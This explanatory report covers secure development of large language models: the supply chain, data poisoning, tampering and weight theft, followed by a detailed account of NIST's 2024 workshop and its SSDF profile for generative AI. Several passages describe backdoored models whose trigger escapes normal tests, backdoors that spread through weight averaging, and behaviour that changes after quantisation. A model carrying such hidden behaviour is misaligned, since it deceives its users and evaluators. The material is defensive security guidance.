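# Secure development of large language models: training data, model files and the supply chain

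## How a language model is built and where it can be attacked

A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text continues. Nearly everything it does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that a training process adjusts until the predictions are good. Secure development of such a model means protecting the training data, code, tools and weights from tampering and theft during the build, and keeping enough evidence for an outsider to check the result. Most organisations download a finished model and adapt it rather than train one from nothing, using rented computers and libraries written by strangers. A product's supply chain is the outside data, models, software and services it depends on.

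Take an invented company that wants an assistant to answer its customers' questions. It downloads an open-weight model (one whose maker has published the weights) with 70 billion parameters, a parameter being a single weight. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter the weights fill about 140 GB. The company trains this model further on 50,000 examples and publishes the result. Its inputs are:

- the base model, which comes with a configuration file and a tokenizer, the file that determines how text splits into the units the model reads
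- the 50,000 examples, each a question with a good answer, drawn partly from real customer requests
- the libraries, chiefly PyTorch (a widely used toolkit for training models) and the packages it needs in turn
- a container image, a ready-made bundle of system files and programs inside which the training job runs
- rented GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, in a cloud provider's data centre

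The company made none of this except the examples and a training script. The list is much longer for a real project of the same size, such as Apertus, a Swiss public effort that publishes its data and code along with its weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists four repositories for successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter model alone, 14 code repositories, seven datasets that the team assembled or curated, and a register of all the other training data.

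### From raw text to a released model

Security engineers call any file that the build consumes or produces an artefact. The table follows the artefacts from one stage to the next.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Who can touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and cleaning | Web pages, licensed datasets, internal documents | Cleaned dataset, labels, tokenizer | Anyone who publishes on a crawled site, data suppliers, annotators, data engineers |
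| Pretraining | Cleaned dataset, tokenizer, training code, container image | Base model; checkpoints (copies of the weights saved part-way) | Training engineers, cluster administrators, the cloud provider, library maintainers |
| Fine-tuning and preference training | Base model, example answers, rankings of answers | New weights, or an adapter (a small file of extra weights) | All of those, plus the base model's publisher and the people who write and rank answers |
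| Evaluation | Candidate checkpoints, test questions, pass marks | Scores and a decision on release | Evaluation staff, outside testers, authors of public tests |
| Packaging | Chosen checkpoint, tokenizer, configuration | Files that other programs can load, documentation | Release engineers, operators of conversion services |
| Release | Packaged files | A download page or a hosted service | The hosting site's operator, anyone with the company's upload password |

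The company in the example does only the work from the third row down. It inherits the results of the first two rows from the base model's maker and can usually inspect little of how they were produced.

Data collection is the stage most open to outsiders. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pretraining mix of about six trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than any staff could read. Engineers use software to remove duplicates, broken pages and personal details. In data poisoning, an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* distinguishes direct poisoning, in which somebody with access to the dataset changes it, from indirect poisoning, in which the attacker contaminates a public source before the developer collects it. Indirect poisoning requires no access to the developer's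 systems. A dataset can also change without an attacker. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that a new routing rule or retry setting in the collection software can alter a dataset's composition even when the sources and the training code stay the same.

In pretraining, a program works through the dataset in many thousands of steps. At each step it has the model predict the next token in a batch of text, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Ettinger and colleagues report that this took about 47 days for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, on 512 and later 1,024 GPUs. Engineers save checkpoints so that a hardware failure does not force them to start over. Malicious code is the obvious threat at this stage, because every library in the training job runs close to the data and the weights. Google notes that training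 frameworks include functions for sending data over networks, which large runs need, and that an attacker who alters the model's code could use them to copy out data or credentials. Attackers have a lot of code in which to hide such a change. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a reference stack of 48 open-source projects, covering everything from data collection to serving a finished model. The stack draws in 11,508 packages and about 392 million lines of code, with nearly four lines from indirect dependencies for each line in the chosen projects.

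A freshly pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model on prompts paired with good answers. *Apertus* (2025) describes a second stage that then adjusts the model towards human preferences and values. In a common form of preference training, people or other models rank alternative answers, and the training favours the higher-ranked ones. Many developers add reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts, for instance by checking the result of a calculation. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) treats fine-tuning and preference training as separate stages because different people can corrupt them. Curators of the example answers can corrupt fine-tuning, while rankers and the people who train scoring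 models can corrupt preference training.

An intruder on the rented machines can also leave the data alone and compromise the training process by editing a configuration file, a scoring function or a saved checkpoint. *Development-time threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit community that catalogues software weaknesses, treats this direct tampering separately from data poisoning. The distinction matters because the company could inspect all 50,000 examples and find nothing wrong.

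The decision to release a model is based on its evaluation results, so an attacker who can edit the test questions or the reference results can make a damaged model look sound. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that cyber agencies of eight countries issued jointly in March 2026, warns that a comparison against compromised reference data is invalid. Tests that nobody has tampered with can also miss a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. A test set of normal questions will probably not contain the trigger.

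Packaging turns a checkpoint into a folder of files that other people's programs can load. OWASP lists tokenizers, vocabulary files, configurations and code alongside the weights, and a change to any file that the model needs in order to run may change what it does. The threat is that somebody with write access to the storage replaces the weights after the tests, so the published scores no longer describe the model that users receive. Packaging itself can also change behaviour. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and Batzolis and colleagues note that a model may appear benign at full precision yet behave differently after quantisation. It is therefore safer to test the files that will ship.

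Weights can be stolen as soon as the first checkpoint is saved. The result of a training run that cost millions of dollars may fit on a single disk. If the owner sells access through a hosted service, a thief who copies the weights gets the product itself and can practise attacks on it in private. The invented company plans to give its weights away, but theft before the release date could still put an untested version into circulation. Its 50,000 examples contain customers' words and need protection whatever happens to the weights.

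### Integrity, confidentiality and availability

Security specialists classify damage by what the owner loses. Poisoned data, a doctored library and a swapped file all cause a loss of integrity, meaning that someone else has influenced what the company's model does. A loss of confidentiality means that someone reads or copies what they should not, such as weights, training data or passwords. Confidentiality is harder to protect in AI projects than in ordinary software projects. OWASP observes that programmers can usually test with made-up records, but training needs real ones, so the sensitive data sits in the development environment, which many people and tools can access.

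Availability means that people can use a system when they need it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) discusses it mainly for running services, which attackers can flood with requests. During development, availability is lost when a checkpoint is deleted, a publisher withdraws a base model, or a cluster goes offline partway through training. Availability and integrity overlap somewhat. NCSC New Zealand uses the term "availability poisoning" for tampering that degrades a model's performance, which compromises the model's integrity and also makes it less useful to its owner.

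A measure against one harm can leave another unaddressed or make it more likely. Comparing a file with its original shows whether it has been altered, but not whether someone has copied it. Keeping a spare set of checkpoints with a second cloud provider protects against loss, but adds another place they could be stolen from.

### Hashes, signatures, provenance, attestation and least privilege

Most of the defences rest on a few ideas that are older than language models.

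- A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any bit of the file changes. The company computes the hash of the 140 GB it downloaded and compares it with the one the publisher posted.
- A digital signature is a proof, which anyone can check, that the holder of a given key or identity approved exactly this file. The company signs its release, so users can tell it from an impostor's upload under a similar name.
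- Provenance is the record of where an artefact came from and what happened to it on the way. An entry might read: examples 1 to 30,000, customer requests exported on 3 March, names removed with version 2.1 of the cleaning script.
- An attestation is a signed statement about an artefact. The training service might sign a statement that this script, this base model and these 50,000 examples produced the file with this hash.
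- Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task requires. The training job can read the examples, but it cannot change them or open the customer database.

Hashes, signatures, attestations and least privilege all have limits. NCSC New Zealand cautions that hashes and signatures check a file only against its source, so a dataset that an attacker poisoned before publication will pass. An attestation provides more information, but the reader has to trust whoever signed it. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who controls the training environment and can therefore obtain a valid attestation for a poisoned run. Least privilege does not detect intrusions, but it limits what an intruder can reach even if nobody notices the intrusion.

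### Why ordinary software security carries over only in part

The usual methods of software security apply with little change to the scripts, libraries and container images around a model. Cesarano and Monperrus call these symbolic artefacts, meaning that a competent reader can work out what they do from their contents. Weights are trained artefacts, and a reader cannot work out their behaviour by inspection alone. A reviewer of source code can find the line that skips a password check, but there is no such line among a model's 70 billion numbers. Comparing two versions reveals that millions of values changed, not what the model will now do differently. Google advises treating a model as a program. On that view, the company should handle its 140 GB download as cautiously as it would 140 GB of unfamiliar software.

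Training data also plays part of the role of code. In a conventional application, a false entry in a customer table mostly affects that customer, but a false training example alters the weights used to produce every answer to every user. Somebody who edits a few hundred of the 50,000 examples is in effect changing the program, and in many organisations can do so without the review required for a one-line code change. Datasets should therefore also have version control, review and restricted write access.

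Training is also hard to repeat exactly. For ordinary software, reproducible builds provide a strong check against a compromised build machine. An independent party compiles the same source code in the same environment and compares hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering. With models, a mismatch is normal even without tampering, because computers round after each addition and the order of a sum therefore affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that varies with the hardware, and the tiny differences compound over the training run. PyTorch has a deterministic mode, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels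 with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that the mode's guarantee covers only one release on one platform.

Recent work suggests that training can be made exactly repeatable, so Cesarano and Monperrus's conclusion that it is inherently non-reproducible, and that comparing outputs is ruled out as a check, now looks too strong. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large Chinese model, describes deterministic GPU routines for both training and use, with minimal loss of speed. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, went further and fixed the order of every operation across different kinds of hardware. Anyone can re-run a chosen step of their training on a single ordinary machine and compare the result bit for bit with the published one, and many auditors, each taking some steps, could cover the whole run. Training ran at roughly a fifth of the speed of optimised PyTorch, for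 a model about one-fortieth the size of the one in the example. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a tractable engineering problem. On this evidence that seems right, though a company fine-tuning with standard tools should not expect an outsider on other hardware to reproduce its weights. An exact replay would expose training on undisclosed data but not a poisoned example in the declared dataset, because the replay would include that example too.

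Finally, a model may have several ancestors. A fine-tuned model descends from its base model and the examples used to tune it. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a larger one, so the small model inherits from both the larger model and the data they used. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, as Ettinger and colleagues did after running one stage of Olmo 3's training twice in parallel. A flaw in any ancestor may pass to its descendants, and Batzolis and colleagues note that backdoors can spread through averaging. Tracing such a flaw requires a record of the model's ancestry, which often does not exist. On Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, uploaders may name a parent model, but the site does not verify what they enter. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report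 in *modelDNA* that more than 60% of the models there document no parentage. If researchers found a backdoor in an older model, the invented company might have no record showing whether its own base model descends from it.

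## The practices companies presented at NIST's 2024 workshop

On 17 January 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes technical standards and guidance, held a four-hour online workshop on developing AI models securely. Nine organisations each gave a 15-minute talk. Six of them were companies, namely OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, IBM and HiddenLayer, which sells security software for AI. Their slides show what they recommended shortly before NIST wrote its own guidance. The slides are outlines, often with only a few words to a line, and the speakers may have added detail aloud.

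### Why NIST held the workshop

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to its Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a general list of practices for building software securely. The companion had to cover generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or other content, and "dual-use foundation models". The order defines the latter as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, such as helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons. A model with safeguards against such uses still counts. The invented company's 70-billion-parameter model is large enough to qualify,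 but whether it does would depend on its capabilities.

NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework for Generative AI*, the slides that opened the day, describes version 1.1 of the SSDF, from February 2022, as a list of outcomes that already applies to AI models, so the companion only had to add what was missing. The companion could also matter commercially, because the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was drafting a form on which the government's software suppliers would attest that they follow the SSDF. Spring and Stanley (2024), in *CISA Presentation for NIST Secure Software Development Workshop for Generative AI*, recommended that the form include any changes made for generative AI. Friedman (2024), in *NIST sees opportunity to update secure software attestation common form*, reported that NIST's Kevin Stine similarly told the workshop that the work could eventually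 lead to changes in the SSDF for government purchasing.

The workshop had three sessions, each with three talks and a joint question period. The opening session covered the main security challenges of language models and generative AI, the next covered secure development, and the last dealt with organisations that use an existing model as a component of other software. On its event page, NIST asked for views on six questions:

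- What changes does SSDF 1.1 need to cover generative AI and dual-use foundation models?
- Which AI-specific considerations should the companion include?
- What else should it include?
- Would something other than an SSDF profile (a version of the framework adapted to one use) meet the order's requirement better, while leaving producers free to choose their technology?
- Which existing resources on secure AI development are the most valuable?
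- What is unique about developing code for these models?

On the day of the workshop, Friedman (2024) reported in *NIST plans to publish companion guide to secure software framework* that NIST planned to release a draft in March. The draft appeared on 29 April and the final version on 26 July, the last of the 270 days, according to NIST's *Secure Software* (2023), a web page that the agency kept updating. President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but by then the talks had influenced the finished document. Booth, Souppaya and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* that NIST gathered the expertise of outside developers and researchers mainly through this workshop.

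### Deciding what to protect

Nick Hamilton of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began with the threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, what they want and how they could get it. Hamilton (2024), in *Securing Large Language Model Development and Deployment*, argued that language models need an updated one, and named four assets for it to cover:

- the weights, which are the product of a very large investment in computation
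- the algorithms, meaning the code that tells the machines how to train
- the training data, which developers increasingly license or process in proprietary ways
- compute, which is so scarce that an organisation cannot simply buy more

Compute is the least obvious of the four. If an intruder takes over rented GPUs, the company renting them loses training time that it may be unable to replace, even if the intruder copies no files. The list suits a company that sells access to a closed model. The invented company, which gives its weights away, would probably put its training data first.

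Hamilton then listed ten risks: data privacy, model integrity, adversarial attacks, misuse of the model, regulatory compliance, dependence on external data, security at scale, insider threats, intellectual property and disinformation. The list mixes different kinds of things. An insider is a possible attacker, intellectual property is an asset, and disinformation is a harm to the public that can occur even if nobody breaches the developer's systems. A working threat model would have to connect them, for example by stating which employees could reach the weights and how, but the slides do not do this.

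The recommended practices fall under four headings. For data, Hamilton listed secure sourcing, secure handling and anonymisation, and for training, secure environments, strong access controls and mitigation of documented risks. Model integrity covers keeping the parameters intact and preventing unauthorised changes. Testing covers evaluations, monitoring for misuse and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers. For the most capable models, Hamilton added a search for unknown risks and collaboration with outside parties. The list is a reasonable outline of a security programme, but it lacks the detail an engineer would need to implement one. For instance, "integrity of parameters" could mean comparing hashes, restricting who can write to the storage, or both.

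David Schulker of CERT, a cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presented a method to help developers tell which of the abundant advice on AI safety matters for their own system. *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems* (Schulker, 2024) uses system theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis technique for complex systems in which losses can occur even when every component works properly. The analyst starts from a loss that must not happen and works backwards to the hazardous states that could lead to it, the component behaviours that produce those states, and the constraints that would prevent those behaviours.

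The worked example is a system that answers questions about military planning orders, which can run to more than 100 pages each. The loss is a planning decision based on faulty information, and the hazard is a wrong answer, which could come from the program that converts text into numbers for searching, from the search itself or from the language model. Possible constraints are data curation, automated testing and a set interval for retraining. Schulker's team found 17 unsafe behaviours, including the model revealing information it should not share and a human failing to oversee the outputs. They compared these with the measurements available in research on language models. Some classes of measurement were unrelated to the losses, and Schulker concluded that the research literature did not help to measure cyber and information security risks. That finding comes from one planning tool in early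 2024 and may not hold elsewhere, but it identifies a specific gap, which most of the other slides do not.

### Data provenance, access to weights and rollback

Mark Ryland, a director of security at Amazon, spoke for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). *Secure Development of GenAI Systems* (Ryland, 2024) sorts uses of generative AI into five groups by how much of the system an organisation builds itself, from using a public chatbot to training a model from scratch. The invented company is in the group that fine-tunes an existing model on its own data.

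Ryland mainly recommended making the provenance and protection of data a "first-class requirement", equal to the protection of code. Before training starts, the company would decide which sources it accepts, how staff clean the examples and who checks their quality. Ryland also suggested reusing an organisation's existing data classification scheme. If the company labels customer requests "confidential" in its support database, they should keep that label when somebody exports them into the 50,000 training examples.

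Ryland called for applying separation of duties and least privilege to data throughout its life, and gave the example of weights, which are "sensitive data with no need for direct human access". This is the most specific access rule in the nine presentations. A training program has to read and write the weights, but an engineer gains little from opening 140 GB of numbers. A company could give only the training service access to the weights and let engineers start jobs and read the scores. Someone who stole an engineer's password could not then simply download the weights, though they might still start a job that copies them out.

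Ryland also discussed how to handle a model that turns out to be flawed. A programmer can usually correct and rebuild ordinary software within hours, but large models cost too much to rebuild often, so Ryland proposed interim measures. A developer can roll back to an earlier version or filter the inputs and outputs. Ryland also mentioned "disgorgement", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The invented company could afford to repeat its own fine-tuning, but it could not rebuild the base model and would depend on such measures if the flaw lay there. Rolling back may not help if a poisoned example was in the dataset from the start, because every saved version may carry its effect.

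Ryland recommended testing at each stage of development, much as programmers test the parts of a program separately and then together. Ryland also said that human experts should attack the model, with software taking over more of the work over time. One suggestion was to vary attack prompts automatically, much like fuzz testing, in which a program feeds software many altered inputs to see what breaks. Ryland cautioned that people in this field often say "red-teaming" when they should be thinking about testing more broadly.

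### Training compared with a software build

Mihai Maruseac's slides for Google (2024) compare training a model with building a program, the automated process that turns source code into something users can run. On this view, a trained model corresponds to the finished program, and tampering with either is equally severe because both can then run an attacker's code or leak data. Maruseac concluded that there was no need to reinvent security for AI. The slides note some differences: data, code, configurations and models are intertwined, developers iterate quickly, and it is hard to establish a trusted history for massive datasets. They don't mention the comparison's biggest limit, that a reviewer can read source code but not weights.

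A diagram shows five kinds of attack on a model as it moves from its developer through the source code, training and a model hub (a public site for downloading models) to its use. An attacker can submit bad code, break into the system that stores the code, introduce a vulnerability through a database or framework, compromise the training process, or compromise the hub or the model itself. The invented company faces the last risk twice, when it downloads the base model and when it uploads its own. None of the five labels refers to poisoned data, perhaps because the diagram follows the pattern of a software build, where data plays a smaller part.

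Maruseac then listed five questions that someone who downloads a model typically cannot answer. As a solution, Maruseac linked to an October 2023 Google post about signing models and recording their provenance. As the table shows, signatures and provenance records are much more useful for answering some of these questions than others.

| Question about a downloaded model | What a signature or provenance record can contribute |
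|---|---|
| Did its creator use safe development practices? | Provenance gives evidence about the steps it records, and nothing about the rest |
| What code trained it? | Provenance can identify the exact version |
| What datasets went into it? | Provenance can list them, if the producer is willing to disclose them |
| Who published it, and are they trustworthy? | A signature identifies the publisher, but the user still has to decide whether to trust them |
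| Could a tampered version have replaced it, during training or after publication? | A signature exposes a replacement made after signing, but not tampering before it |

Even a partial answer would help the company, which may currently know little about its base model beyond the name.

### Changes to the SSDF, task by task

David Beveridge, HiddenLayer's vice president of engineering, gave the most direct answer to NIST's question about what to change. The SSDF arranges its tasks in four groups, with codes that begin PO (prepare the organisation), PS (protect the software), PW (produce well-secured software) and RV (respond to vulnerabilities). Beveridge (2024), in *Secure Use of LLMs and Gen AI Systems*, went through them in note form. The main suggestions were:

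| SSDF task | Change that Beveridge proposed |
|---|---|
| PO.1.1, PO.2.1 and others: set requirements and roles | Include data scientists and the engineers who build and run models; protect training data |
| PO.3.2: run development tools securely | Scan outside models, watch the machines that run training for intrusions, and record where models came from |
| PS.1.1: restrict access to stored code | Apply the same restrictions to models and training data |
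| PS.2.1: let buyers verify a release | Sign models, and list the libraries and versions used to train and run them |
| PS.3.1 and PS.3.2: archive releases and record provenance | Keep all models, and trace any that derive from somebody else's |
| PW.6.2: choose and configure build tools | Ban inherently insecure file formats such as pickle |
| PW.7.2: review code | Scan models for backdoors, try attacks on them and check for bias |
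| RV.1.3: disclose and fix vulnerabilities | Count poisoned training, biased models and newly found ways around safeguards as vulnerabilities |

The ban on pickle is unusually concrete, and staff can enforce it by checking file types, without judging the model. Pickle is a format in which the programming language Python saves data, and a pickle file can contain instructions that run as soon as somebody loads it. If the invented company's base model came in this format, loading it could give the publisher, or anyone who had altered the file, control of the company's machine. The ban doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, which works the same way in any format. Beveridge also wrote that most models have executable code embedded in them. That is a fair warning about pickle, but a file that stores only numbers and their labels contains no such code.

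The notes read like a working list, and some end in question marks, including those on archiving metadata and on standards for bias checks. At the end Beveridge recorded two general complaints. One was that data science, operations and product teams have no clear division of responsibility. The other was "Runtime Controls missing", meaning that the SSDF has no protections for a model in use, such as software that detects attacks as they arrive. The SSDF omits these because it covers how producers develop software, not how customers operate it. Booth and colleagues kept that boundary in the Profile, NIST's finished companion document.

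HiddenLayer had a commercial interest in some of Beveridge's advice, because it sells the model scanning and attack monitoring he recommended. The talk opened with statistics on the scale of the danger, including a forecast about AI attacks "through 2022" that was already out of date. A month later, Harkins (2024), in *Secure Use of LLMs and Gen AI Systems*, presented nearly the same slides for HiddenLayer at a workshop of the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. After NIST published its guidance in July, HiddenLayer described itself as "uniquely positioned to help organizations" act on it. The advice may still be right, and banning pickle or restricting access to training data requires no HiddenLayer product. But the case for scanners and runtime monitors depends on how many attacks they catch, and the slides give no evidence of that.

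### Models as parts of larger systems

IBM and Microsoft spoke in the session on using existing models. In *Foundation Models and their Use in Software Systems*, Karthikeyan Natesan Ramamurthy of IBM Research (2024) argued that making each model trustworthy is necessary but not sufficient. Ramamurthy gave the example of an email assistant in which one language model summarises a message, another decides whether it is important and a third automatically replies to unimportant messages. If the second model wrongly classifies an urgent message as unimportant, the third may send a well-written reply when it should not have replied at all. Ramamurthy added that nobody had yet rigorously studied how to govern such a system as a whole.

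IBM had compiled an atlas of 44 harms from AI, and Ramamurthy separated familiar risks from new ones. The slides list data poisoning among the familiar risks, which they describe as having well-defined measurements and defences, and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) among the new ones. The claim about defences applies to models that predict or classify, so it gives little assurance to a company training a model to write free-form answers, which often have no single correct version to check against. Ramamurthy also cited 2023 research showing that fine-tuning on a handful of adversarial examples can undo a model's safety training. The invented company uses 50,000 examples, so it should repeat its safety tests after fine-tuning rather than rely on the base model's results.

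Ramamurthy presented the data pipeline behind IBM's own models. It gives each document an identifier, removes exact and near duplicates, detects the language, and filters for licence terms, personal information, hate and profanity. The identifiers help security by letting staff trace a suspicious document to its source. The filters mainly serve legal and quality purposes, and a carefully written poisoned document could pass all of them.

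Vivek Vinod Sharma, a security architect at Microsoft, described an approval process in *NIST Secure Use of LLMs and Generative AI Systems*. A central team receives each proposal to develop a generative AI system and brings in the right specialists. The project must then complete a security assessment and a "responsible AI" assessment of its possible effects on people. Both assessments lead to a decision to proceed or stop, and a separate team approves each phase of release. Senior leaders must approve any exception to policy for deployment. This process gives named people the power to stop a project, but its value depends on what counts as failure, and the slides give no criteria for that.

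Sharma closed with advice to label and block sensitive data, log activity, validate plugins, inspect prompts for abuse, and carry out threat modelling and adversarial testing. The advice on plugins, which are add-ons that let a model use other software, appears under the heading "Data Poisoning". The term usually means something else, so two companies that both report guarding against data poisoning could be doing quite different things.

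### Adapting existing practice or adding new tools

Speakers from OpenAI, AWS, Google and HiddenLayer all treated training data and weights as assets to protect alongside code, and all were concerned with whether a model had been altered. Akin's *NIST Hosts Workshop on Secure AI Software Development* (2024), a law firm's summary of the day, highlights the overlap with existing cloud and "big data" security, the need for continuing attention after release, and a whole-system approach.

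The speakers disagreed about how much was new. Spring and Stanley titled one slide "Generative AI is Software" and pointed to guidelines that CISA and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had issued with other agencies two months earlier. Henry Young of BSA, a trade association of software companies, took a similar view. BSA's *Cybersecurity for Generative AI* (2024) recommends starting from existing frameworks and writing further guidance only as needed. It lists five possible gaps (purpose, adaptability, data dependency, complexity and autonomy) but doesn't explain them. Google's position was close to this one. HiddenLayer's was the furthest from it, since Beveridge wanted specialised scanners and monitors. Ryland took a middle position, extending familiar controls to data and adding filters because large models are hard to modify.

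Which view is right depends on the attack. Existing methods catch a swapped model file, but no established software check would flag a poisoned example that reads like an ordinary sentence and comes from an approved supplier. Ordinary practice should come first because it is cheaper and better tested, but AI-specific methods are still needed. Beveridge's own notes partly support this order, since most extend an existing SSDF task and only a few are requests for something the framework lacks.

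Like HiddenLayer, other organizations had something to sell or promote. Ryland cited Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails as an example of a filter, alongside a rival tool from Nvidia, and Ramamurthy's pipeline ran on IBM's watsonx products. Google promoted its Secure AI Framework, though Maruseac's stated goal was open standards. BSA (2024) pointed out in its notice of Young's talk that its Framework for Secure Software applies to generative AI. By contrast, Hamilton recommended no OpenAI product in the slides.

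The slides are also weak evidence of what the companies did. Hamilton listed strong access controls, but the talk did not reveal how many OpenAI employees could copy the weights. Sharma described a process already in place at Microsoft but did not say how many projects it had stopped. None of the nine presentations includes an audit, or a measurement of how often staff followed a practice or what it prevented. A buyer who wants assurance from one of these companies would need to ask for such records.

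The speakers also offered few thresholds. A company that accepted every recommendation would still not know how many of its 50,000 examples to inspect by hand, or how poor a test result should block a release. The division of labour was unclear too. Ryland listed data owners, model owners, fine-tuners, application developers and infrastructure providers as sharing responsibility but assigned no tasks to any of them, and the invented company is a data owner, a fine-tuner and a model owner at once. The question was still open five months later. Livesay (2024) reported in *IBM to NIST* that IBM had asked the agency to specify in its draft which duties fall to those who make a model, those who build systems on it and those who buy those systems.

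## NIST's profile for AI model development and how to apply it

The Profile NIST published in July 2024 is a table of 48 tasks. Booth and colleagues kept the 42 tasks of SSDF 1.1, added AI-specific advice to 32 of them, and wrote six new ones. The Profile does not include the SSDF's examples of how to carry out tasks, so a developer needs both documents.

### The SSDF's four groups

Each of the SSDF's four groups contains practices, and each practice has one or more tasks. Booth, Ogata and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2*, a draft revision, define the groups almost exactly as version 1.1 does:

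- Prepare the Organization (PO) covers the people, processes and tools that should be ready before any particular project. Here the invented company would decide who may approve a dataset and which machines may run training.
- Protect the Software (PS) covers tampering and unauthorised access, as well as the information users need to check that a release is genuine.
- Produce Well-Secured Software (PW) covers design, outside components, coding, review and testing. It is the largest group, with 19 of the Profile's 48 tasks.
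- Respond to Vulnerabilities (RV) covers weaknesses that remain in a release. The developer has to find them, fix them and deal with whatever caused them.

The groups are not sequential stages, so a company that first thinks about RV when somebody reports a backdoor may find that it kept no earlier version to return to.

### How to read an entry

In the code PS.1.1.R4, PS is the group, and PS.1 is the practice of protecting code and data from unauthorised access and tampering. PS.1.1 is the task of storing code so that only authorised people and programs can reach it. R4, the fourth recommendation under that task, is to permit only indirect access to model weights. An organisation should do the R items and consider doing the C items. The N items are notes with background information.

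NIST also rates each task as high, medium or low priority. High-priority tasks are critically important to the security of AI model development compared with other tasks. Medium-priority tasks directly support that security, and low-priority tasks are beneficial but generally no more important than most others. Since 21 tasks are high, 22 medium and five low, the ratings do little to help a small company decide where to start.

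The profile assigns a priority to each task and a letter to each item within it, so a high-priority task can include items that are not recommendations. PS.1.1 is a high-priority task, but its suggestion to prevent all human access to weights is only a C (consideration). A company could leave engineers some supervised access and still follow every recommendation in the task.

### What the Profile adds to SSDF 1.1

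PO.5.3, a high-priority task, is to continuously monitor how software behaves in the development environment. Booth and colleagues recommend watching every component that hosts a model or its weights, configuration or training data, and raising an alert when activity passes a risk threshold. They leave the threshold to the developer. The invented company could base its threshold on the size of outbound transfers. Its weights fill 140 GB, and a training job normally sends out little more than scores and logs, so a transfer of several gigabytes should prompt a phone call. A thief could still copy one gigabyte a day and finish in 140 days, so the company also needs a limit on the running total.

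PS.1.2 is the task of protecting data for training, testing, fine-tuning and "aligning" (preference training) from unauthorised access and modification. Developers should monitor the integrity of all this data and the confidentiality of whatever is not public. They should also consider storing it securely for later reference. Investigators can then go back to the examples when they look for a vulnerability's root cause (RV.3.1). But if a company's examples contain customers' words, keeping them longer also gives attackers more to steal.

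PS.1.3 extends the same protection to weights and configuration. It recommends storing them separately from the data, restricting access, and adding measures in proportion to the risk, such as encryption, approval by more than one person, or machines with no network connection. Its recommendation to monitor confidentiality applies to "closed models only". The invented company plans to publish its weights and could take this as permission to skip the monitoring, but skipping it before the release date would be a mistake.

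PW.3 is an entirely new practice, checking data before use, and has three tasks:

- PW.3.1 (high priority) is to analyse data for signs of poisoning, bias, homogeneity and tampering. The suggested methods range from anomaly detection to fact-checking, with no indication of which works against which attack.
- PW.3.2 (medium) is to track where data came from and to document which data have no known origin. This is a realistic demand, since many datasets have gaps that no later effort can fill.
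- PW.3.3 (medium) is to include adversarial samples, examples of hostile input, in the training and testing data so that the model resists attacks better. The developer is then putting hostile text into its own dataset and should label it clearly, or a reviewer may mistake a real attack for a deliberate addition.

In the first SSDF, from April 2020, PW.3 referred to requirements for outside software. NIST moved those tasks elsewhere in 2021 and retired the number, but the Profile now uses it for something else. A contract that cites PW.3 should therefore also name the document.

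### What the Profile leaves out

The Profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating a model, and building it into other software. It excludes deployment and operation. It covers the cybersecurity of training data but not other data governance questions, such as whether a company may lawfully use a customer's request. Booth and colleagues state that the Profile and the SSDF address only cybersecurity risk, and refer readers to other NIST documents for privacy, intellectual property and bias.

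The boundary around deployment is blurred. One recommendation under RV.1.1 is to log, monitor and analyse all inputs and outputs of AI models, which looks like part of operating a service. The invented company can do this for the assistant it hosts, but not for copies of the weights that other people run on their own machines.

The Profile also makes no distinction between human-written and AI-generated source code, on the grounds that developers should check all source code for vulnerabilities before using it. *Turning Secure Software Development into a Measurable Practice*, published two years later by the non-profit Center for Internet Security (CIS), contains the same advice that AI-generated code needs the same review, testing and validation as human code. This standard seems right, although it doesn't settle who will review the code when software produces it faster than people can read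 it.

Booth and colleagues accept that nobody can track every aspect of how data and training shaped a model's final weights. They advise organisations to secure what they can and document what their practices do not cover. The first gap the invented company would document is the base model's pretraining.

### Workshop suggestions beside the final text

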